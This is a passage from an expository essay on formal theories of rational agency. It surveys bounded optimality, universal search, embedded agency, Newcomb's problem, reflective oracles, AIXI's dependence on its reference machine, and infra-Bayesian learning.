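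A theory that required agents to use the fastest program for every task would therefore sometimes require a program that doesn't exist. But Blum constructed his functions for this purpose, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary problems are like them. It also doesn't undermine strict bounded optimality, because the ever-faster programs keep getting longer, and any real machine can hold only a finite number of programs, one of which must score at least as well as the rest. At most, the theorem implies that for some tasks the best program keeps changing as machines get larger.

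Universal search is evidence against Wyeth's view, at least on paper. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single method for all problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a number. It runs every possible program at once, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. If a program of $\ell$ bits would solve the problem, Levin's method takes at most $2^{\ell}$ times as long as that program and the check together. This factor stays the same however large the problem is, but it can be enormous. If a program of only 100 bits could find and check an answer in a millionth of a second, Levin's method would be guaranteed to finish only within about 40 million billion years.

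Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5. His method spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit, and another tenth calculating those limits for the input in question. It spends the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If $p$ is any program with such a proof and $t_p(x)$ is its time limit on input $x$, then the method takes at most

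$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on the input. Blum's theorem doesn't apply, because the method ignores programs without proofs. The constants are still hopeless in practice. Hutter's estimate of $c_p$ doubles with every extra bit in the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits, about a line or two of text, it is more than $10^{302}$ steps. He had earlier designed a version of AIXI that outperforms every other agent limited to time $t$ and length $l$, but it needs a time of around $t \times 2^{l}$.

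Hutter's result bears on the dispute about matrix multiplication, in which one commenter pointed out that faster methods get more complicated. Hutter proved that, if one ignores constants, a single program is nearly as fast as any program with a proof and nearly as short as the shortest. So there can be a short description of how to be fast on large enough inputs, but it isn't much use for inputs of ordinary size. Hutter asked whether searches for the fastest program on very large inputs typically end in programs that are slow on practical ones. He thought the known examples suggested that they do, but allowed that people might not have found better methods.

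Computer scientists are still finding general laws about limited resources. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that any computation that takes $t$ steps on a standard kind of Turing machine can be done with only about $\sqrt{t \log t}$ units of memory. For a trillion steps this is a few million units, up to a constant factor. The best previous result, from the 1970s, saved only a factor of about $\log t$. Williams's method takes far longer to run, so it is little practical help to an agent short of both time and memory. But the result applies to every such computation, and a theory of bounded agents could use laws like this even if it never identified a single best agent.

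Halpern and Pass found a different kind of obstacle, which is that a game may have no Nash equilibrium when computation lowers the players' scores. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Now suppose a player loses 2 points for using a program that randomises and 1 point for using a program that always plays the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move scores at least as well on average as randomising before these deductions, and better after them. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching to another move, so the game has no equilibrium.

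The problem remains if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A program that tosses at most $T$ fair coins can only produce probabilities that are whole-number multiples of $1/2^T$, and one third isn't among them. But it can get extremely close to one third, so there is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing programs. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising is free and there are finitely many basic programs and types of player. Their example shows that a familiar theorem of game theory doesn't hold in general when computation reduces players' utility. It isn't evidence against a single theory of how one agent should choose, and every player in it still maximises expected utility, with the effect of computation included.

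Supporting Wyeth's doubt would require a theorem that any method that works well at practical sizes on a wide range of tasks must have a long description. Neither Blum's theorem nor the result on vanishing equilibria implies this, and the constants in universal search are specific to particular methods. Even such a theorem would rule out only a simple agent and would still allow a simple definition of the best one. Russell and Subramanian, for example, expected the best designs to be "rather arcane" but defined what makes them best in one line.

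### The five tests

Both general theories pass the limit test, with qualifications. A bounded-optimal agent becomes an EU maximiser once its machine is fast enough to run the ideal program without delay, provided that such a program exists, which it doesn't for AIXI. To recover EU maximisation in an uncertain world from Ortega and Braun's theory, one has to let $\beta$ grow for the agent's actions and set it to zero for its observations. This is because they use the same formula for beliefs about the world, where a very large $\beta$ describes an extreme optimist who expects only the best outcome.

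The second use of $\beta$ gives the theory its best result on the shared-repair test. If $\beta$ is negative for observations, the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. At $\beta = -1$, it values a bet that pays 1 or 0 with equal chance at 0.38 instead of 0.5. Ortega and Braun can therefore use their formula for limited thinking to describe cautious agents and people's well-known dislike of bets with unknown odds. Allais's choices are harder to explain. They suggest that $\beta$ may change with the context or that some further bias may be at work, and either is a new assumption. The mathematics also carries over to observations more completely than the explanation does, because $\beta$ measures the agent's resources when applied to actions but how friendly or hostile the agent expects the world to be when applied to observations.

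Halpern and Pass explain each anomaly with a different penalty on utility. To explain why people ignore later evidence, they penalise taking in each piece of evidence. If each signal is right 70% of the time, a correct guess adds 1 to utility and reading a signal subtracts 0.1, then reading one signal is worth 0.60 and reading three is worth only 0.48. To explain why tennis players vary their serves imperfectly, they penalise randomising. The framework is the same in both cases, but the penalty is different, as the separate-models view predicts.

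The theories' results are only partly robust. Asymptotic bounded optimality is robust to changes in the machine's speed, but whether a game has an equilibrium depends on exactly what the model penalises. Ortega and Braun's formula depends on how the modeller counts options. If the modeller lists the worse of two options twice and gives all three entries equal starting probabilities, the chance of choosing the better one at $\beta = 1$ falls from 73% to 58%. Giving the duplicates a starting probability of a quarter each restores the 73%, but the formula does not require this.

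Models that include the effort of thinking do better on the prediction test. Halpern and Pass consider a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of a fixed number of rounds. In each round, each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with −5. Standard game theory says that both will defect from the start, because defecting is better in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. In experiments, people often cooperate. One way to do so is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. The best reply to this strategy is to cooperate until the final round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires the player to keep count. If the game lasts 100 rounds and rewards lose 10% of their value with each round, that gain is worth only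 about 0.00005 at the start, so even a tiny penalty for the effort of remembering the round would outweigh it. This explanation can be tested by showing players a counter of the remaining rounds, which should change their behaviour if the effort of counting is what keeps them cooperating.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues ran a test of this kind for anchoring in 2018. They varied the penalties participants faced for each second they took and for each error. People adjusted their first guess less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, as the model predicted. An anchoring bias of fixed size would not change in this way. Bounded optimality and information costs both predict this pattern, so the experiments support the idea that people trade accuracy for time but don't show which theory describes the trade correctly.

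## Agents that are part of the world they model

Someone playing a video game watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can directly access her brain. AIXI relates to its environment in the same way, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). But a brain or a computer is a physical object in the world it is trying to predict, and other things in that world can damage, copy or read it.

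AIXI also can't exactly describe a world that contains itself, because its hypotheses are all programs and no program computes its actions. If two AIXIs play a game, each faces an environment that is not among its hypotheses, so the theorems that guarantee good predictions no longer apply. Simply giving AIXI more powerful hypotheses doesn't help, because finding the best action across a set of hypotheses usually takes more power than running any one of them.

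Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, divide the difficulties of an embedded agent, one that is part of its world, into four problems.

- Decision theory: how can an agent compare its options when its own choice is one more fact about the world it is reasoning about?
- Embedded world-models: how can it model a world that is larger than it is and that includes the model?
- Robust delegation: how can it trust a more capable successor, or its own future self, without predicting exactly what that successor will do? A driver visiting a new city plans her route, but not her every step.
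- Subsystem alignment: how can it stop its parts from working against it? An agent that wants to save the world might create a part that cares only about raising money, and this part might suggest plans that raise money by destroying the world.

Demski and Garrabrant regard these four problems as aspects of a single one. To an embedded agent, for instance, its future self is another part of the environment, so building a successor and keeping its own goals are much the same task. Their position is a version of the view that the anomalies point to a successor theory of agency. The four problems do have a common source, but they may still need different solutions.

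### The five-and-ten problem

In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as it can. It has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. The program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10.

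If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it seems obvious that it will take the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true, and the program does not take the $10.
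3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can prove this by reasoning about its own code.
4. Löb's theorem of 1955 states that a logical system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So P does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

Every statement in this argument is true, but the program goes wrong by treating a logical "if" as a prediction of what would happen if it chose the other option. Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty, because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to taking the $10. Calculating probabilities conditional on taking the $10 then requires dividing by zero.

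An agent that is slightly unsure what it will choose can use the formula, but may still get a bad answer. Suppose an agent turns right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. It will associate turning right with being broken, and may keep turning left for that reason alone. It could instead try each option at random now and then, but these trials can also mislead it. An employer who can read a guard's code might overlook one random theft but refuse to hire a guard whose policy is to steal. The guard's random thefts would therefore make a policy of stealing look more profitable than it is.

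### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, raises a similar difficulty without involving proofs. A player sees a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that one, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

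Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the player's choice. In dollars,

$$EU(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

so she should take one box. Causal decision theory counts only what her choice brings about, and her choice can't change what is already in the box. If she thinks there is a probability $q$ that the million is there, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and both are worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever $q$ is. The predictor doesn't need to be very good for the two theories to disagree. Any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

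Both calculations maximise expected utility, so the instruction to maximise it doesn't settle the choice until someone decides which probabilities to use. Supporters of the evidential calculation point out that people who take one box usually leave rich. Their opponents reply with cases where a choice is a symptom of whatever causes the outcome but doesn't affect the outcome itself. If a gene caused both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, giving up smoking would be evidence of not having the gene but would not help prevent cancer.

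A card game in Demski and Garrabrant shows that judging single actions can also give a different answer from judging policies. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If the card is low, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. This policy loses 50 cents on average, while never showing her card loses 25 cents.

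Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Alice follows the policy she would have chosen before drawing. Demski and Garrabrant object that this makes sense only if her earlier self could foresee every possible situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

### Reflective oracles

Agents that can read each other's code may still be unable to predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes. The players also could not both predict each other perfectly, since whichever was about to lose would switch.

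In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult it. A program asks it whether some program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if it is exactly *p*.

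Allowing the oracle to answer randomly when a probability exactly equals the threshold prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

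To choose between two actions, 0 and 1, an agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

where $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ are the expected utilities of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. If action 0 brings $20, action 1 brings $15, and $20 has a utility of 1, the probability is 0.375. The oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

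Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents maximise expected utility in the causal sense and play a Nash equilibrium when they meet. Reflective oracles therefore pass the limit test, because they recover both ordinary EU maximisation and ordinary game theory. However, the agents must all share the same oracle, and if a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play. Whoever sets up the problem also has to specify what would happen after each action. The program in the five-and-ten problem had to work that out for itself, so reflective oracles avoid that problem but don't solve it.

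Reflective oracles also help agents that have to learn about one another. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game come to predict each other well if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might use and plays the best response to it. If that response is missing from the other player's list, adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore her best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list.

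In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proposed a solution in which the list contains every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. Such a program can also work out the best response to any mixture of these strategies, so the best responses are already on the list. Their agents repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current beliefs, and act for a while as if it were true. They come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, even in a game whose rules they don't know.

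Leike and Taylor returned to the subject with Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They report that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supply a proof and show that the strategies are limit-computable, so a program can approach them by successive guesses.

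### Putting AIXI inside its world

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012 with their model of space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme form, the agent is a set of bits in the memory of the computer that runs the world, and the rest of the world can overwrite them. The best agent is the initial setting of those bits that leads to the highest expected utility. This resembles bounded optimality, with the whole world in place of the agent's machine. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition requires an extremely intelligent designer who views the world from outside and chooses which agent to put in it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

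Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change to AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" has a single set of hypotheses that predict its own actions as well as its observations. None of these hypotheses describes the process that actually chooses its actions, so they consider the worst-case sequences of actions. In an extremely simple environment that repeats each action back as the next reward, some sequences prevent the agent from ever becoming reliably confident of this pattern. An apparently minor technical change, rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1, fixes this in every environment without randomness. Nobody knows whether it also works in environments with randomness, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the sequences that cause the problem.

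In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues combine this joint prediction with hypotheses rich enough to include agents of the same kind. They use reflective oracles and also propose an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its hypotheses can consult. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so what the agent learns about itself can change its beliefs about other agents.

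The effect is clearest in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar program. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. Defecting is better by 2 whatever the other player does, so causal agents defect. But if an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will choose as it does, then on the evidential calculation cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 and defecting is worth −2.2. On this calculation, cooperating is better whenever the chance is above 62.5%.

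Meulemans and colleagues also explain why an agent might expect others to resemble it. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives a universe with two copies far more weight than any particular universe with two unrelated agents. They prove that such a prior links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its surroundings, whichever universal computer one uses.

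This link explains how an agent's choice can be evidence about others, but a causal theorist can accept this and still deny that the evidence is a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential calculation because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it suits today's AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks defecting is rational, and the second is mainly about convenience. The result on the agreement test is therefore poor so far. Both teams put agents inside the world they model, but they chose between causal and evidential reasoning before proving anything about how those agents behave. Fallenstein and colleagues chose causal agents, which defect, and Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential agents, which can cooperate.

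### Wyeth's three levels

Wyeth thinks many of these disputes mix up different questions. In the series *Meta-theory of rationality*, he separates theories of the best action, the best policy and the best agent to build. He describes them as rungs on a ladder, with the most simplified at the top.

| Level | What it compares | Examples | General solution | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory | Actions, for an agent walled off from its world | Causal decision theory | Arguably AIXI | Economics, finance, reinforcement learning |
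| Policy theory | Rules for choosing actions, when the world may read the rule | Functional decision theory and some forms of evidential decision theory | None | None that he knows of |
| Agent theory | Physical agents, including how they compute | Embedded agency, bounded optimality | None | Robotics, though more as engineering than theory |

The theories become less elegant and less useful further down the ladder. Wyeth explains this by arguing that each simplification makes it easier to prove things and to build working programs. At the bottom, the best thing to build probably depends on the details of the universe and may not even be intelligent. For example, it might be a boat if a flood is coming. The theories also suit different users, since a person can follow advice about actions but might have to rewire her brain to follow advice about the best possible agent.

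Wyeth judges each level by three standards. A theory's results should not depend on arbitrary choices in its definitions, an agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified, and engineers should be able to approximate the theory through gradual adjustments, as in machine learning. Action theory does best on all three. Wyeth is fairly convinced that functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning, is correct within its domain. But he thinks this domain is very narrow unless agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly. He expects the lower levels to be useful mainly as concepts, and doubts that anyone needs a precise theory of them to build the first safe general AI. He admits that he may be motivated to believe this because he worries that the problem is hopeless otherwise.

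This is an unusually explicit version of the separate-models view, because Wyeth predicts where each model will be useful and explains why. But he also concedes two important points to the successor-theory view. He notes that nearly everyone expects a theory of embedded agency, once it exists, to be the best theory of rationality, and he says that agent theory should ultimately decide between causal and evidential decision theory. If so, the levels are not independent, because a theory at the lowest level would settle disputes at higher ones.

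In Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential calculations disagree about whether the player should take one box or both, but they agree about what an engineer should do if she is building a program to play the game. Suppose that the predictor will inspect the program before deciding what to put in the box. A program that takes one box will earn $990,000 on average, and one that takes both will earn $11,000. Because the engineer's decision affects what the predictor puts in the box, both calculations favour building the first program.

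A causal theorist can accept all this and still say that a player facing a box that is already full or empty should take both boxes, because being the kind of agent that makes a bad choice can be an advantage. On this view, the engineer and the player have different questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other, which is close to Wyeth's original point. Demski and Garrabrant think that such problems look easy to people because people see them from outside the game, as the engineer does, while an embedded agent has to decide from within it.

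The engineer's answer also depends on which worlds she expects. Wyeth would build a program that takes one box for a world full of such predictors, but says that without experience of them, it is unclear which programs they would reward. He would take one box himself, because a predictor might work by simulating him and he might be the simulation. If there is an even chance of this, taking one box adds $500,000 to the real player's average winnings, while taking both adds only $500. So even a causal agent who cares about the real player's winnings should take one box. This argument fails if the predictor reads his neurons instead of simulating him. A theory of agents might therefore settle the dispute only once someone fills in the details that the problem leaves out.

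### How much depends on the reference machine

Even AIXI, at the top of Wyeth's ladder, has trouble with his first standard, because its behaviour depends on the choice of universal computer. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much damage a bad choice can do. For any policy that a program can carry out, one can design a universal computer that gives a large weight to a hypothesis that predicts the same observations as AIXI's ordinary beliefs while the agent follows the policy, and zero reward forever after it deviates. The threat of zero reward can keep AIXI following the policy, which never produces evidence against the hypothesis, so AIXI never learns that the hypothesis is false.

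Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the design gives this hypothesis a weight of about 99%. AIXI then expects deviating from the policy to earn less than 0.01 on average, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. If the policy is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI scores one third, while random guessing would score one half. The computer that causes this need not look extreme, since an ordinary program needs at most 7 extra bits to run on it.

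Prediction alone is much less sensitive to the choice of universal computer behind Solomonoff's prior. Changing the computer changes the total number of prediction mistakes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no theorem of this kind is possible for AIXI. An agent sees only what follows from the action it took, whereas a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal computer. Extra exploration would help, but the method they discuss requires an agent to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Wyeth suspects that giving AIXI long records of past interactions could overcome its dependence on this choice.

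Embedding the agent does not remove this weakness. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar failure for agents that predict their own actions and plan a fixed number of steps ahead. If these agents gradually plan further ahead, they eventually do what is best according to their own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be dogmatic about actions they never try.

### Links to the other anomalies

Joint prediction passes the limit test much as reflective oracles do. Wyeth and Hutter show that if one assumes the agent and its environment are independent, the combined hypotheses recover AIXI's predictions up to a constant factor.

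The shared-repair test gives a mixed result. Reflective oracles let agents predict themselves and one another, and also explain why players randomise, but these two problems are closely related. The agents still have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter call these assumptions a serious limitation because they leave it unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

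Oesterheld and colleagues designed their theory of choice for a more distant anomaly, agents' uncertainty about mathematics, but it does better with the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that one of their agents repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. A hypothesis that always recommends the $10 and predicts a reward of $10 is right whenever the agent tests it, so the agent never has grounds for rejecting it. In the long run, the agent must take the $10 almost every time. That one theory helps with both anomalies counts in favour of the successor view, but the result depends on repetition and guarantees nothing about a choice that the agent faces only once.

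None of these theories has yet passed the prediction test. Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as idealised models of current AI systems that predict actions and observations together. If the comparison holds, such a system should be more willing to cooperate with a copy of itself than with a stranger in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The causal agents of Fallenstein and colleagues would defect against both.

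## When no available hypothesis is true

Suppose a Bayesian agent gives the true description of its world a starting probability of 1 in 1,000. Because the agent predicts by averaging over its hypotheses, it assigns any series of observations at least a thousandth of the probability that the true description assigns, however long the series. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the agent's total score is at most 10 bits below the true description's. With a starting probability of $w$, the limit is $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. When the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses, $w$ is zero and the limit is infinite, so this argument no longer guarantees good predictions.

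Bayesian guarantees need realisability, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) argues that no agent can count on this in the real world. An agent has to start with a limited class of hypotheses, and it can't work through one that takes more computation than it has. The true hypothesis takes more, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex. Gelb quotes Vanessa Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

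A commenter on Gelb's post pointed out that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose someone labels networks of points by one of two rules. The label is either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Both numbers are impractical to compute for large networks in general. But a learner can ask about a network of 50 points in which every pair is linked, and the answer will be 50 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

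### A learner that is confident and wrong

One of Gelb's examples is a learner that watches coin flips. It assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it assigns a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next flip. If heads and tails in fact alternate, its estimate settles at 50%. All its hypotheses are false, but no other fixed bias would predict the flips better.

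Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 1,023 flips, at the end of a run of tails, the learner is 95% sure that the coin's chance of tails is between 64% and 70%. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, and the learner is then 95% sure that the chance of tails is between 31% and 35%. The range keeps shrinking as the data accumulate, but the estimate swings between one third and two thirds forever. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't come up at all in the next run.

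Learning theorists usually deal with false hypotheses by comparing the learner with the best strategy in some class instead of with the truth. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) reports that such guarantees are hard to obtain outside simple prediction tasks. When an agent sees only the results of its own choices, they can be impossible for infinite classes of strategies. Another approach lets the agent hold hypotheses that leave parts of the environment unspecified. The agent then needs a way to choose without assigning a single probability to every event.

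### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| C | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

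Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. An EU maximiser who prefers A to B must think red more likely than black. If she prefers D to C, she must think black or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and therefore black more likely than red. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A yellow ball loses under both A and B and wins under both C and D, so under that principle it should not affect either preference.

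Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 how to make sense of these choices. Their agent has a set $C$ of probability distributions and values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(A_i) = \min_{p\,\in\,C}\;\sum_j p(S_j)\,u(O_{ij})$$

It then chooses the act with the highest value. If $C$ contains every mix of black and yellow, the values are proportional to the last column of the table, and the agent prefers A to B and D to C.

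Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had derived his. They kept independence only for mixtures with an outcome that is the same in every state. They also added an axiom that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The urn shows why someone might accept this axiom. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have an unknown chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to decide between them gives a chance of one third, whatever the split between black and yellow.

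The rule does not determine which distributions belong in the set. Someone who is sure that there are at least 20 black and 20 yellow balls has worst cases of 1/3, 2/9, 5/9 and 2/3 for the four bets, and makes the same choices. If she included every possible mix, a bet on black would be worth nothing to her.

### Partial hypotheses

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built a theory of learning agents, called infra-Bayesianism, on the same rule. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) starts from the observation that an agent may be able to learn some property of its world, such as "every other digit is 0", even if it can't learn the whole. The agent represents this property as the set of all probability distributions in which every other digit is 0. The set leaves the remaining digits open instead of giving them probabilities of 50%. The hypothesis can therefore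 be true even if the rest of the world is far too complicated for the agent to model.

The agent evaluates a policy under such a hypothesis by assuming the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. Appel and Kosoy call whatever picks this distribution "Murphy". The agent can also give ordinary prior probabilities to many partial hypotheses and average over them, while still assuming the worst within each.

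Gelb shows the difference with a bet. Omega, a powerful predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes, and will ask one of them. The other player may answer or decline. A right answer gains $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer doesn't influence the truth, so the bet seems to be worth an average of 5 cents. But he has only a 25% chance of being right on both questions. Omega can predict his answers, so whenever he would get at least one question wrong, which is 75% of the time, it can ask him that one. He then loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might select the question. In the worst case, any answer would lose money on average, so she declines.

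### Updating without abandoning a plan

An agent that considers worst cases can easily undermine its own plans. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It can't assign probabilities to two possible worlds.

- In the copying world, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In the reversing world, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

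The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which earns at least 0.5 on average. Matching the coin earns only 0.25 in the reversing world. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent discards the possibility of tails, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

Appel and Kosoy solve this by having the agent keep track of what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which contributes 0.5 in the copying world and 0.25 in the reversing world. After an observation, each member of the set has a probability distribution $\mu$, a weight $\lambda$ for the part of the future that is still possible, and a fixed amount $b$ from the part that has been ruled out. Its value for a reward $f$ is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. Here $\lambda$ is 0.5 in both worlds.

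| Answer after heads | Copying world | Reversing world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. Its plan stays consistent, but the value of an action now depends on what would have happened in a case that the agent knows did not occur. A Bayesian can ignore that case because, with only one distribution, it adds the same amount to the value of every option and doesn't change which is best.

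### What these agents can learn

Kosoy and her colleagues have studied learning mainly in bandit problems, named after slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the outcome. In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm has a fixed distribution of outcomes. In a robust one, the true hypothesis gives each arm a set of distributions, and an adversary picks from that set in every round. If $V^*$ is the best average reward that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

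$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, found an algorithm whose regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of these problems, so its average shortfall per round falls to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the approach to more general problems, including some with several states. Neither paper guarantees that an agent could run its algorithm in a reasonable time.

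Kosoy and Pathak provide such a guarantee for one special case. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. Their learner starts by assuming that very few average outcomes are possible. The fewer there are, the better an arm's worst case looks, so the learner tends to choose arms it knows little about. If an arm's average outcome falls too far outside the assumed range, the learner widens the range, which it needs to do only about $\log T$ times. The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, even though it assumes an adversary will do its worst under any given hypothesis.

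### Predictors and embedded agents

Appel and Kosoy also use worst cases to deal with Newcomb's problem. The agent considers one world in which the predictor expected it to take one box and another in which the predictor expected it to take both. They add a rule that the agent gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if it does something the predictor didn't expect. The worst case for any policy is then a world in which the prediction was right. That worst case is $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one.

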